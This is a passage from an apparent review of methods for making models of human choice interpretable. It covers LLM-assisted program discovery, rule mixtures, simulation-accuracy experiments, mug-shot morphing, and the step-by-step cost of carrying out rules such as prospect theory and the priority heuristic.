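A second component, the Cleaner, looks for parameters that nearly duplicate each other or barely vary between people, and prompts the language model to simplify the program. For example, if a program uses only the product of two parameters, the values 2 and 3 give the same predictions as 1 and 6, so a psychologist could not treat either parameter as a measure of someone's personality or ability.

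DisCo's programs had lower (better) BIC scores than the standard models in tests of planning, learning and memory. In the memory task, they averaged 51.95, compared with 61.81 for the standard model. Without the Validator, the discovered models tended to violate behavioral constraints and had less consistent associations with outside measures of cognition. The Validator's checks remove meaningless parameters and programs that score well by illegitimate means, which matters for interpreting the model. But a very long program could pass every check, and a reader would still have to work through it.

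### One program, step by step

The simplest well-fitting program that Wang and colleagues found for human players is about 50 lines long. It takes the result of one round and returns the probability of each move the player could make next. For example, it might be given a round in which the player, who chose rock the round before, beat the opponent's rock with paper.

**Parameters.** The first lines name ten parameters, including two learning rates and the values of a win, a loss and a tie. The code contains no numbers for them, because the optimizer fits them separately. A reader who has only the code can't continue without numbers, so the ones below are invented.

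To value the player's latest move, the program uses a table of 27 values, one for each combination of the player's earlier move, an opponent's move and the player's latest move. It also uses a record of how often the opponent has recently played each move. If those frequencies are 0.5 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.2 for scissors, and the three relevant table entries are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, the value of having played paper is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.19. The code does this in one line, which calls a function named einsum with the argument 'i,j,k,ijk->', and a reader who doesn't know that notation cannot continue.

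The program treats a reward of 0.3 as a win, −0.1 as a loss, and anything else as a tie. In the game, players gained 3 points for a win and lost 1 for a loss, so the code evidently uses points divided by ten. A reader who enters 3 for a win will get the value for a tie.

If a win is worth 1 to the player and the move's current value is 0.19, winning is a good surprise of 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. With a learning rate of 0.5 for good surprises, the move's value rises to 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.595. This is the standard learning rule, and most readers could follow it.

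The program forgets by multiplying all 27 table entries by a parameter called q_decay_rate, and then adds part of the new value to the three entries it used. A decay rate of 0.9 keeps 90% of each entry's value, though many readers would expect it to remove 90%. The program discovered for the language model GPT 5.1 does remove 90% at that rate, because it multiplies its table by one minus the decay rate.

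**The opponent's habits.** The program then gives more weight to the move the opponent just made. Larger wins and losses increase this adjustment. With an adjustment of 0.4, the frequencies become 0.70 for rock, 0.18 for paper and 0.12 for scissors.

The program uses these frequencies to calculate a value for each possible next move, and adds a "stickiness" bonus to one of them. Wang and colleagues describe this as a bias toward repeating one's last action, which here would be paper. But the code adds the bonus to the move stored in `last_agent_choice`, which isn't updated until the program's final lines. When the bonus is added, the variable therefore appears to hold rock, the move from the round before. A reader who trusts the description would give the bonus to the wrong move.

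Finally, the program scales the values and converts them into probabilities with exponentials. The scaling makes the next choice more random after a big surprise.

This calculation covers one round out of 300. The program carries 33 numbers from each round to the next, so predicting the player's fiftieth move means repeating the calculation for every earlier round, unless someone supplies those numbers.

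A reader could still infer from the code that players come to favor moves that have worked in similar situations, and that they track how often the opponent plays each move but not the order. This helps predict which way a player's choices will shift after a win, but not the player's exact next move.

### Searching for a shorter equation

Symbolic regression limits the search to equations, which can be much shorter than a program. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) used a version that combines evolutionary search with a language model. Each of their 2,640 participants played a supplier who could promote a product to one of two customers. The promotion raised that customer's probability of buying, and the participant earned money for every sale.

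In one problem, the promotion raises customer A's probability of buying from 0.10 to 0.11 and customer B's from 0.05 to 0.10. Participants tended to choose the customer with the larger increase, here B. When the increases were equal, they tended to choose the customer who was more likely to buy before the promotion. Anyone can use this description to predict a choice without a calculator.

The discovered equations differ from the description, however. Hong and colleagues report that the equations rely mainly on quantities such as the probability after the promotion. Suppose the promotion raises A from 0.90 to 0.95 and B from 0.10 to 0.20. The description favors B because its increase is larger, but an equation that gives enough weight to the final probability favors A. A reader needs the equation and its coefficients to know which consideration outweighs the other.

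### Mixing rules that people could apply

Another way to keep a model readable is to build it from simple rules chosen in advance. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) does this for the gambles in choices13k. The model has twelve rules with no fitted parameters, and each rule either picks one of the two options or abstains. A companion paper, *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026), describes eight such rules. The table applies them to a choice between $40 for sure and a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise.

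| Rule | What it does | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Compares the lowest payoffs | $40 |
| Best case | Compares the highest payoffs | Gamble |
| Most likely payoff | Compares the likeliest payoffs | Gamble |
| Salience | Follows the payoff comparison with the largest contrast | Depends on how one measures contrast |
| Regret | Minimizes the largest gain one could miss | Gamble |
| Disappointment | Avoids the largest drop from the likeliest payoff | $40 |
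| Left only | Ignores the right option | Left option |
| Right only | Ignores the left option | Right option |

Most of these rules are easy to apply, but the salience rule is harder to apply from its one-sentence form. The contrast between $100 and $40 is larger in dollars, which favors the gamble, but the contrast between $0 and $40 is larger in proportion, which favors the sure amount. A reader would need Seror's exact definitions to know which contrast counts as larger.

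The model's prediction comes from weighting the rules. Each rule f gets a score based on features of the two gambles, and the scores become weights:

q_f = exp(α_f + β_f · ψ) / Σ_g exp(α_g + β_g · ψ)

ψ is a list of numbers that describe the pair of gambles, such as how complex the tradeoff between them is. The fitted parameter α_f is the rule's basic score, and β_f sets how each feature raises or lowers it. The sum in the denominator runs over all the rules. The predicted probability of choosing the left option is the total weight of the rules that pick it, divided by the total weight of all the rules that don't abstain.

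Seror's model predicts choices in the choices13k data set almost as well as the strongest benchmark, Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories. Its mean squared error is 0.0117, compared with 0.0114 for the mixture of theories and 0.0222 for expected utility with a learned payoff curve, so it closes about 97% of the gap between the two benchmarks. It also transferred well to an independent data set, where the mixture of theories did much worse, and it fitted almost none of the noise when Seror scrambled the data.

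But the mixture is much harder to use than its parts. Suppose the gamble is on the left, and the rules that favor it are left-only, regret, most-likely and best-case, with weights of 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Together they give the gamble a probability of 0.55. Seror found that regret loses weight as complexity rises, while salience and the attention rules gain it. On a more complex pair, the regret rule might therefore lose 0.10 of its weight to the salience rule. If every rule still picks the same side and salience favors the sure amount, the gamble's probability falls to 0.45, and the predicted majority switches to the sure amount.

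A reader therefore needs the weights, which contain all the model's fitted parameters. Twelve rules require 11 × (1 + d) parameters, where d is the number of features, so even ten features would require 121. Around half of the weight goes to the attention rules, which ignore what the gambles pay. Seror takes this as a sign that many online participants were not paying attention. For a reader, it mostly means that predictions should be closer to 50%.

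A shorter list of rules might be easier to use. In the companion paper, Seror measured how well a few rules can account for each person's choices. In the largest data set, three rules (salience, most likely payoff and regret) recovered 82% of the pattern that remained after allowing for the attention rules. But this analysis assigns a rule to each choice after the choice is known, while a reader making a prediction must decide which rule applies beforehand.

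### Different programs with the same predictions

In Hong and colleagues' promotion task, people's choices can't show which of two rules they are using. One person might choose the customer whose probability of buying rises more. Another might work out the chances of zero, one and two sales under each option, calculate the expected number of sales, and choose the option with the higher number. The second rule takes much more arithmetic than the first, which needs only one comparison. But the difference between the two expected numbers always equals the difference between the two increases, so both people will make the same choice in every problem.

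Programs don't have to be mathematically equivalent to fit the data about equally well. Their predictions may differ only in situations that rarely occur in the data, or by amounts too small to detect among people's inconsistent choices. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) list this as a key challenge for automated search. According to the announcement of Castro and colleagues' work, different runs produced quite varied programs with consistent accuracy. Wang and colleagues likewise found many programs of differing complexity that predicted about equally well.

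This weakens conclusions drawn from any single program. Wang and colleagues concluded that strong language models keep more complex models of their opponents than people do, partly because the program they selected for people tracks only how often the opponent plays each move. In their language-model summaries, most well-fitting programs included some model of the opponent, and nearly all learned values from rewards. The claim about learning values therefore depends less on which program the researchers picked.

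Other evidence can sometimes separate the candidates. Jagadish and colleagues suggest recording brain activity, since programs that predict the same choices may imply different underlying values and surprises. Hong and colleagues changed what people saw. Prospect theory applied to the full distribution of sales predicted choices well, even for participants who had not seen that distribution. When they showed it to half of the participants, those participants' choices changed substantially, which would be surprising if people had already been working out the distribution for themselves.

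Having several equally accurate programs is partly an advantage in a simulation test, because the researcher can give readers the one that is easiest to carry out. A reader who learns to compare the two increases in the promotion task will also predict every output of the expected-sales rule. From that perfect score, the researcher can conclude that the reader can predict the model, but not that the participants whose choices trained it were comparing increases.

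## Testing a description by having someone else use it

A researcher can test how useful one person's description of a rule is by asking a second person, who sees only the description, to predict the rule's outputs for new cases. The share of predictions that match the actual outputs is the second person's *simulation accuracy*.

Suppose someone has been choosing between gambles and explains, "I took the one with the better worst case." A reader given that explanation will predict that the person takes $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. If the explanation is "I played it safe unless the prize was really big," the reader has to guess whether $100 counts as really big. Readers can sometimes predict correctly just from what they know about people, so researchers also ask comparable readers to predict the same cases without the explanation. The second group's score is the *no-explanation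 baseline*, and the difference between the two groups' scores is how much the explanation helped.

### Describing one's own choices

In *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, Arrieta and Nielsen (2024) used this test to study how people choose. They suspected that people turn to explicit procedures when decisions get harder, and reasoned that a procedure should be easier to describe than a gut feeling.

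In the first experiment, 1,508 online participants each made 25 choices between two lotteries. The lotteries had two, three or ten possible payoffs, depending on the participant's group. Buttons showed each lottery's expected value, variance, lowest payoff, highest payoff and chance of the highest payoff. The people who later read the descriptions had the same buttons, so participants and readers shared a vocabulary and didn't have to calculate these values themselves.

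At a random point after the first several choices, each participant unexpectedly had to write a message explaining how they had made their last five choices. The participant would earn $5 if another person used the message to correctly guess one of those choices, picked at random. Participants could not look back at the lotteries. They knew the reader would see the five pairs in a different order with the lotteries relabeled, so a message like "I chose lottery 1 the first time" would be useless.

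Another 963 people, whom Arrieta and Nielsen call replicators, then guessed the describers' choices. Each made five guesses about each of three describers, for the same $5 bonus. Only some of them saw the messages. The main analysis covers only the half of the pairs on which the describers disagreed most, because when nearly everyone picks the same lottery, a replicator can guess the choice without a message.

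| Payoffs per lottery | Correct guesses without the message | Gain from the message | Gain in the share of describers whose choices the reader guessed perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 56% | 4.6 points | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 53% | 12.0 points | 14.2 points |

The messages hardly helped with the two-payoff lotteries, but with ten payoffs they raised accuracy to about 65%, a significantly larger gain than in either of the simpler groups. If harder problems simply led people to use more complicated rules, or to choose more erratically, one would expect the messages to help less as the number of payoffs grew. Arrieta and Nielsen found the same pattern when they replaced the human readers with GPT-4.

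Even at 65% accuracy, the readers were wrong about more than a third of these choices. Better messages could not have prevented all of those errors. Each describer saw two of the pairs twice, and 39% of those in the ten-payoff group changed their choice at least once. No description could have let a reader predict both answers in those cases. This limit does not apply to descriptions of a fixed choice model.

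The second experiment replaced lotteries with charities. One thousand participants chose which charity should receive a possible $1,000 donation, from either two or six options each time. The screen listed nine attributes of each charity, such as its area of work and administrative costs, but not its name. Guessing one charity out of six is harder than guessing one out of two, so the 708 readers always saw two, the describer's choice and one other. Messages raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points when describers had chosen from two charities and by 14.7 points when they had chosen from six. The difference between these gains narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.062), but met it (p = 0.042) when Arrieta and Nielsen excluded people who had written their message before the tenth choice. They had predicted in advance that procedures would take some time to develop.

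### What replicability measures

Arrieta and Nielsen use the gain from a message to measure how describable a person's way of choosing is, and they treat describability as a sign that the person followed a procedure. They accept that this sign is imperfect, since some procedures are hard to describe and some easily described choices involve no procedure.

Other evidence from the lottery experiment fits their interpretation. Readers guessed every choice correctly for 47% of the people who said they had used a shortcut, compared with 29% of the rest. Readers also spent slightly less time per choice on the people they guessed perfectly (16.5 seconds) than on the others (18.3 seconds). The people they guessed perfectly were more consistent, with 26% changing their choice on a repeated pair, compared with 43% of the others. However, readers will have guessed some of these people perfectly by luck,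 because guessing at random on three pairs gets all three right one time in eight.

The experiments do not establish what changes when a decision becomes complex. People may switch from gut feeling to a procedure, or they may always use procedures and switch to simpler ones. They might also become more aware of how they are choosing. Arrieta and Nielsen argue against greater awareness because people in the different groups made different choices. This is weak evidence in the lottery experiment, since the lotteries themselves differed, but stronger evidence in the charity experiment, where the choices were more comparable. People who chose from six charities also expected readers to guess fewer of their choices, which would be surprising if they had become more aware of their own method.

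The gain does not measure whether a description is correct, because an accurate one can produce no gain. Arrieta and Nielsen note that their baseline already accounts for any procedure readers can guess for themselves, such as always taking a lottery that is better in every outcome.

It is hard to tell whether a message is useful by looking at it. Longer messages did not lead to better guesses, and neither did messages containing words like "first" and "then", although readers did better with messages that felt to them like a step-by-step process. The simplest procedures were easy to replicate. When a describer had looked at the same single button for all five choices, readers were more likely to guess all five correctly. But people used that approach about as often with two payoffs as with ten, so it does not explain why messages helped more with the complex lotteries.

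A description may also work less well outside the problems it was written for. In *Procedural Decision-Making in Response to Complexity* (2025), Arrieta and Nielsen registered a plan to have 2,000 new people apply the collected descriptions to 20 pairs of lotteries each, with some pairs repeated. If someone using the same description chooses differently when a pair is repeated, the inconsistency comes from the person applying it. In the cross-domain follow-up, Arrieta and Nielsen reported that people were significantly more inconsistent on complex lotteries. They also noticed that the more complex lotteries were always less like the ones the description was written for, because descriptions of choices between two-payoff lotteries were tested on lotteries with two and ten payoffs, and descriptions for ten-payoff lotteries on lotteries with ten and 20. The follow-up, planned for 3,300 people,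 compares three payoffs with 13 and 11 with 21, so that every description has to work on unfamiliar lotteries.

### Using a rule without being able to state it

Arrieta and Nielsen's describers explained their own choices, but someone who studies a neural choice model has to work out a rule from its outputs before describing it. Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, tested whether people could do this with rules far simpler than those a network learns.

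Each participant watched a computer respond to a sequence of twelve letters. After each input, a or b, the computer showed an output, x or y. The outputs followed a fixed rule, but participants knew only that they were not random and might depend on the inputs. Participants then saw twelve more inputs and predicted the output after each one without feedback, earning $0.35 for every correct prediction.

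Finally, they described the rule in writing. Each description had a 10% chance of going to a graduate student in a quantitative field, who would have to predict a new sequence from the description without seeing the examples. The describer would earn $0.35 for each output the student got right.

Kendall and Oprea used eight rules of four kinds:

- **Fixed pattern:** The outputs repeat in a cycle and ignore the inputs. In the simplest version, they alternate between x and y.
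- **Instruction:** The input determines the output. For example, a gives y and b gives x.
- **Switch:** One input changes the output and the other leaves it as it was.
- **Hybrid:** One input always gives the same output, and the other switches it.

Each kind came in a version with two internal states and one with three. A state is what the computer has to keep track of between inputs. For instance, the three-state instruction rule gives y only after two b's in a row, so the computer has to store whether the last input was a b.

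The researchers counted a participant as having extracted a rule if at least 11 of the 12 predictions were right, which would happen by chance about three times in 1,000. They call putting the rule into words *articulation*. To score it, they translated each description into a formal diagram of a rule, without seeing the true rule or the participant's predictions, and checked whether the diagram reproduced the examples. The articulation rates therefore come from the researchers' reading of the descriptions, not from the graduate student's predictions.

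In the main treatment, only one rule with up to three states fitted the examples. The 99 participants did as follows:

| Kind of rule | Extracted, two states | Articulated, two states | Extracted, three states | Articulated, three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 76% | 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Instruction | 64% | 56% | 22% | 15% |
| Hybrid | 35% | 20% | 29% | 8% |
| Switch | 22% | 19% | 5% | 2% |

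On average, participants extracted a rule 41% of the time and articulated one about 31% of the time. The gap was widest for the three-state hybrid, which 29% could use but only 8% could state. One participant who had just successfully predicted its outputs wrote, "I'm sorry, you're on your own with this one." Others who had predicted well doubted there was a rule at all. Including a second treatment, Kendall and Oprea put the overall articulation rate at 65% of the extraction rate.

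They conclude that much of what people learned was implicit, meaning that it guided their predictions but they could not put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though. The prediction test allowed one mistake in twelve, but a description had to match a correct rule completely, so someone using a nearly correct rule could pass the prediction test and still fail on the description. One participant who had extracted the three-state hybrid correctly wrote that a b always gives x and that a y can appear only after two or more a's in a row, but thought that the y's were otherwise random.

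Lack of effort explains less of the gap. Nearly 85% of participants gave an at least partly coherent description of one or more rules, and the gap remained whether or not the researchers included people who never described any rule.

A reader's low score on a test of a machine-found rule can be a fair measure of the description and still underestimate what the description's author has learned.

### What made the rules hard

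Participants who extracted the hardest rules usually extracted the easier ones too, which suggests that the rules had a common order of difficulty across participants. Changing the example sequence but not the rule made much less difference than changing the rule.

Kendall and Oprea compared 14 measures of complexity to see which ones matched this order. Two measures did best, and both concern how much information a person must process to apply the rule:

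- ***Partition complexity*** is the smallest number of distinct patterns in the past inputs and outputs that a person must tell apart to predict correctly.
- ***Sparsity complexity*** is the number of past inputs and outputs that a person has to pay attention to.

In the two-state instruction rule, a gives y and b gives x, so a person needs to distinguish only two patterns and look only at the latest input. In a switch rule, a switches the output between x and y, and b leaves it unchanged. A person then needs to look at both the latest input and the last output, which makes four patterns to distinguish. Both rules have two states, but 64% of participants extracted the instruction rule and only 22% extracted the switch rule.

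The two measures had rank correlations of two thirds or more with both extraction and articulation. Measures of how irregular the letter sequences looked were poor predictors. So was the number of states, although Oprea had earlier found that it affects how burdensome people find it to carry out a rule they are given. With only eight rules, the exact ranking of the 14 measures is uncertain, but the instruction and switch rules show why counting states is not enough.

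The idea behind sparsity complexity also applies to gambles, although Kendall and Oprea tested it only on letter sequences. A reader needs one number from each gamble to compare worst cases, but every payoff and probability to calculate expected values.

In the second treatment, 101 people saw examples that fitted between two and 20 rules. When their predictions clearly followed one of these rules, it was the simplest by partition or sparsity complexity more than two thirds of the time. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked the simplest rule less than a third of the time.

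This preference could mislead someone who describes a neural choice model. Suppose the model takes a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100, and a sure $35 over a 50% chance of $90. "It always takes the sure amount" fits both choices, and so does prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters. The first rule is much easier to think of. But if the choice is between a sure $40 and a 90% chance of $100, prospect theory predicts the gamble, and a reader who has the simpler description will predict the wrong choice.

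### Naming what a network responds to

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a way for ordinary people to describe what a neural network has learned. Their network models the decision a judge makes after an arrest about whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. They trained it on mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict this decision from the defendant's face alone. Judges jailed about 23% of defendants overall, but the rate was 20.4 percentage points higher in the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail than in the quarter with the lowest.

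When people looked at pairs of real mug shots and guessed whom the judge had jailed, they were right only 51.4% of the time, even with feedback and payment for correct answers. Two real faces differ in many ways, most of which don't affect the network's prediction. The researchers therefore created pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in ways that did affect it.

Ludwig and Mullainathan started from the network's gradient, which gives the small change to an image that would raise the prediction the most. Following the gradient alone soon produces an image that no longer looks like a face. To prevent this, they trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. They then changed a face step by step, staying within the realistic faces this system could produce, until the predicted chance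 of jail had risen or fallen. They call this *morphing*. In one pair of faces, the predicted chance was 13% for one and 41% for the other.

The first test of the method used a network that predicted age. People picked the older of two morphed faces 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair color. So the method could convey a feature that people already had a word for.

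54 people each looked at 50 pairs of faces morphed by predicted detention. They guessed which face had the higher prediction and learned the right answer after each guess. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. At the end they described the differences they had noticed, and research assistants sorted the comments into categories. Nearly 40% of the participants mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

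The researchers deliberately did not name the feature themselves. They compare the morphed faces to the inkblots in a Rorschach test, in which an imaginative observer can see almost anything. If many people independently describe the same feature, they are less likely to be imagining it, but the feature could still be irrelevant to the network's predictions. The researchers therefore had a separate group of 343 people rate real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, and compared these ratings with the network's predictions for 9,604 cases it had not been trained on.

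Better-groomed defendants had lower predicted chances of jail, but grooming explained only about 2.5% of the variation in the network's predictions. Adding gender, age, race, skin tone, several psychological ratings and people's own guesses raised the total to only about 24%. Some of the rest may be error in the network's predictions, but much of what the network responds to could still be unnamed.

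A figure of 2.5% means the description gives a reader very little help in predicting the network's output. If the ratings and predictions both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a person who always picks the less well-groomed of two random defendants will agree with the network about 55% of the time. Even that rate assumes the person judges grooming by the average of about 11 people's ratings per face. Two individual raters' scores for the same face correlated at only 0.14, so a lone reader who knows that grooming matters may still not see it as others do.

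Ludwig and Mullainathan then looked for a second feature. They trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed, so that grooming could no longer help it predict the decision. When 52 people described how faces morphed with this network differed, the differences that stood out most were in how wide, round or puffy the faces were. The researchers call this feature "heavy-faced". They report that the two features together explain far more of the original network's predictions than any other factor they considered, apart from gender.

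Both features also predicted judges' decisions. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the most well-groomed quarter of defendants than for the least well-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least heavy-faced. After a journal had accepted the paper, the researchers repeated the main analyses on 19,009 cases they had set aside untouched, and got similar results.

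The names therefore describe real discoveries about the network, and probably about judges, that people who worked in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about. But they indicate only the direction of each effect, not how much it matters relative to everything else in the face.

### Descriptions that fit the examples but not the model

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions of a different kind of model, one that detects objects in photographs. Developers want to know which kinds of photograph such a model gets wrong. Slice discovery algorithms are supposed to help by sorting the model's errors into groups of similar images, called slices. A person then describes what the images in a slice have in common, such as "stop signs in the snow".

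Earlier evaluations had often judged a slice by whether people could find a description that fitted most of its images. Johnson and colleagues also checked whether the description was true of the model. Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each wrote descriptions for 12 slices, marked which of the 20 images in each slice fitted the description, and rated how hard it was to write. Some slices came from two leading algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors.

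The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino was significantly better than the random errors.

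Students found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than the random ones. Their descriptions of the algorithms' slices fitted about 13 out of 20 images, compared with 9 for the random slices. But descriptions that fitted more images were not more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the algorithms' slices.

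The way the algorithms select images can explain this. Suppose a model misses the broccoli in 30% of all photographs that contain it, and in 30 of 100 photographs of broccoli on pizza. An algorithm that looks for similar errors might pick 20 of those 30. Anyone who sees them will think the model fails on pizza, although its error rate there is the same as its overall rate. Researchers can make the same mistake when they read through the cases in which a theory does worst, as Agrawal and colleagues did. A pattern in those cases might be just as common among the cases the theory gets right.

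The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. Several students said they wanted to see more images than the 20 in the slice, and one wanted to retrieve others from the data set while writing, to check how good the description was.

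## Judging whether people can carry out a rule

A reader can have a complete, accurate statement of a rule and still get its predictions wrong because the calculation is too long or too easy to get lost in. A rule's *implementation cost* is the time or effort a person needs to carry it out, or the errors they make in doing so. Researchers who ignore it may mistake trouble with arithmetic for a failure to understand the rule. They can estimate it roughly before recruiting anyone by working through a few cases themselves and counting the steps.

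### Two routes to the same $40

In the choice between a 50% chance of $100 and a sure $40, prospect theory predicts the $40. Its two formulas fit on two lines, but with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, it takes ten steps to get from them to the prediction:

1. Find the value of the prize: 100^0.88 ≈ 57.5.
2. Find the value of the sure amount: 40^0.88 ≈ 25.7.
3. Raise the probability of winning to the power γ: 0.5^0.61 ≈ 0.655.
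4. Do the same with the probability of not winning, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which again gives 0.655.
5. Add the last two results: 0.655 + 0.655 = 1.31.
6. Divide 1 by γ: 1 / 0.61 ≈ 1.64.
7. Raise the sum to that power: 1.31^1.64 ≈ 1.56.
8. Divide to get the weight of a 50% chance: 0.655 / 1.56 ≈ 0.42.
9. Multiply the weight by the value of the prize: 0.42 × 57.5 ≈ 24.2.
10. Compare 24.2 with 25.7 and pick the larger, which is the sure $40.

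The two values are close, so a small error can change the prediction. A reader who rounds the weight from 0.42 to 0.45 gets 25.9 in step 9 and predicts the gamble.

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a rule that gives the same answer without weighting or adding. A person who follows the priority heuristic compares the options on one feature at a time and stops at the first difference that is large enough. For gains, the features are the minimum gain, then the probability of the minimum gain, then the maximum gain. According to *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, a difference in minimum gains is large enough if it is at least a tenth of the maximum gain, and a difference in probabilities is large enough if it is at least 0.1. On the $100 gamble, the steps are:

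1. Find the minimum gains: $0 for the gamble and $40 for the sure amount.
2. Subtract: the difference is $40.
3. Take a tenth of the largest gain: $10.
4. Compare: $40 is more than $10, so stop here.
5. Pick the option with the higher minimum gain, which is the sure $40.

Other cases take longer. In one of Brandstätter and colleagues' problems, students chose between a 50% chance of €500 and a 10% chance of €2,500. Both gambles have a minimum gain of zero, so the reader has to go on to compare the probabilities of winning nothing, which are 0.5 and 0.9. That difference is large enough to settle the choice, and the heuristic picks the €500 gamble because it is less likely to pay nothing. Of the 41 students, 36 also chose it. A researcher who tried only the $100 gamble would underestimate how long the heuristic takes on problems like this one.

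A researcher also can't swap one rule for the other to save readers work, because the two can make different predictions. If the chance of winning $100 rises to 90%, prospect theory predicts that people will choose the gamble. The priority heuristic still predicts that they will choose the $40, as it does at any probability short of certainty, because the minimum gains remain $0 and $40.

The heuristic also leaves some details for the reader to settle. If the largest gain is $130, the reader is supposed to round a tenth of it, $13, to a "prominent" number, such as 10 or 20. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* gives general definitions of the minimum and maximum outcome for gambles that mix gains and losses, because earlier work had described them only verbally. A researcher who works through several cases by hand will probably find gaps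 like these before readers do.

### Timing the steps

Counting a rule's steps treats comparing two numbers and raising a number to a fractional power as equally hard. *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) breaks decision strategies down into elementary operations, such as reading a number, adding two numbers or comparing them, and estimates how long these operations take.

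Seven adults learned six strategies for choosing among job candidates and used each one on 20 problems. In weighted adding, for example, they multiplied each of a candidate's ratings by the attribute's importance, added the products, and chose the candidate with the highest total. The ratings were hidden in boxes on a computer screen, and a box opened only if the strategy required it next. The researchers therefore knew which operations each problem needed and could estimate the time per operation from the total times.

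The table applies their estimates to the $100 gamble. It counts a division as a multiplication, and counts a calculation once if the reader can reuse the result.

| Operation | Seconds each | Expected value | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a number | 1.19 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Multiply or divide | 2.23 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Add | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract | 0.32 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
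| Compare | 0.09 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Raise to a fractional power | No estimate | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **5.9 seconds** | **6.5 seconds** | **13.9 seconds, plus the powers** |

On this problem, the priority heuristic saves no time over expected value, because the gamble has only one payoff to multiply. It can save time on larger problems. For two gambles with five possible payoffs each, calculating expected value takes 20 reads, ten multiplications, eight additions and a comparison, or about 53 seconds. If comparing the minimum gains is enough to decide, the priority heuristic takes about 16 seconds, mostly for reading the ten payoffs.

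The 13.9-second total for prospect theory leaves out most of the effort, which is in computing powers. Few people can work out 1.31^1.64 in their heads, so the rule is practical only for readers with a calculator. The total is probably too low even for the steps it includes, because Bettman and colleagues' participants multiplied single digits, such as an importance of 6 by a rating of 4, which is much easier than multiplying 0.42 by 57.5. But a reader who knows that prospect theory values a 50% chance of a prize at about 37% of that prize can skip the powers, multiply once, and finish as quickly as with expected value.

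These estimates are better for ranking rules than for predicting exact times. With four candidates and three attributes, weighted adding takes 24 reads, 12 multiplications, eight additions and three comparisons. The estimates for these steps add up to 62 seconds, but participants took 48 on average. Bettman and colleagues' full model also adjusts for the person, the session and practice. The estimated times for comparing (0.09 seconds) and for discarding an option (1.80 seconds) are hard to separate because strategies that need many comparisons also discard many options.

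Still, the model explained 84% of the variation in response times. A model that counted only how many numbers people read and one that treated all operations as equal each explained 75%. The time per operation did not depend noticeably on the strategy, so it is reasonable to apply the estimates to a new rule. It did vary from person to person, and allowing for this raised the variation explained from 84% to 90%.

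Time is only one part of how hard a rule is to carry out. People's ratings of their own effort correlated only .29 with the time they took. Participants made errors on about 12% of all the problems. Weighted adding accounted for 27% of these errors and elimination by aspects, which involves no arithmetic, accounted for 32%, so arithmetic alone does not explain the errors. Elimination by aspects requires people to find the most important attribute, discard every candidate below a cutoff, and repeat with the next attribute until one candidate is left. People may have made more errors with it because they had to remember which candidates and attributes they had already dealt with.

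### Operation counts for trained models

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether operation counts predict how well people can simulate trained models. They recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

Each person worked out the yes-or-no output of three models: a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, a logistic regression, and a small neural network with three hidden units. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Worksheets led people through the arithmetic for the regression and the network. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. People could see their earlier work but had no blanks for redoing the arithmetic.

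| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing gives the right answer half the time on either question, so the 54% accuracy on the network's changed inputs is no better than guessing. Even with a worksheet that spelled out each multiplication, four people in ten got the network's original output wrong.

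People took longer on models that needed more operations. Their accuracy clearly fell as operations increased for decision trees, but not for regressions or networks, which varied less in size. Some people spent more than half an hour on a single network. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations, but only the networks were that large, so the difficulty may come from another feature of networks.

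The researchers counted what the computer does, which can differ from what a person does. At each branch of a tree, the program looks up an input, checks whether it has reached the end, and makes a comparison. A path of five branches takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. But a person looking at a drawing of the tree can see where a path ends without checking at each branch.

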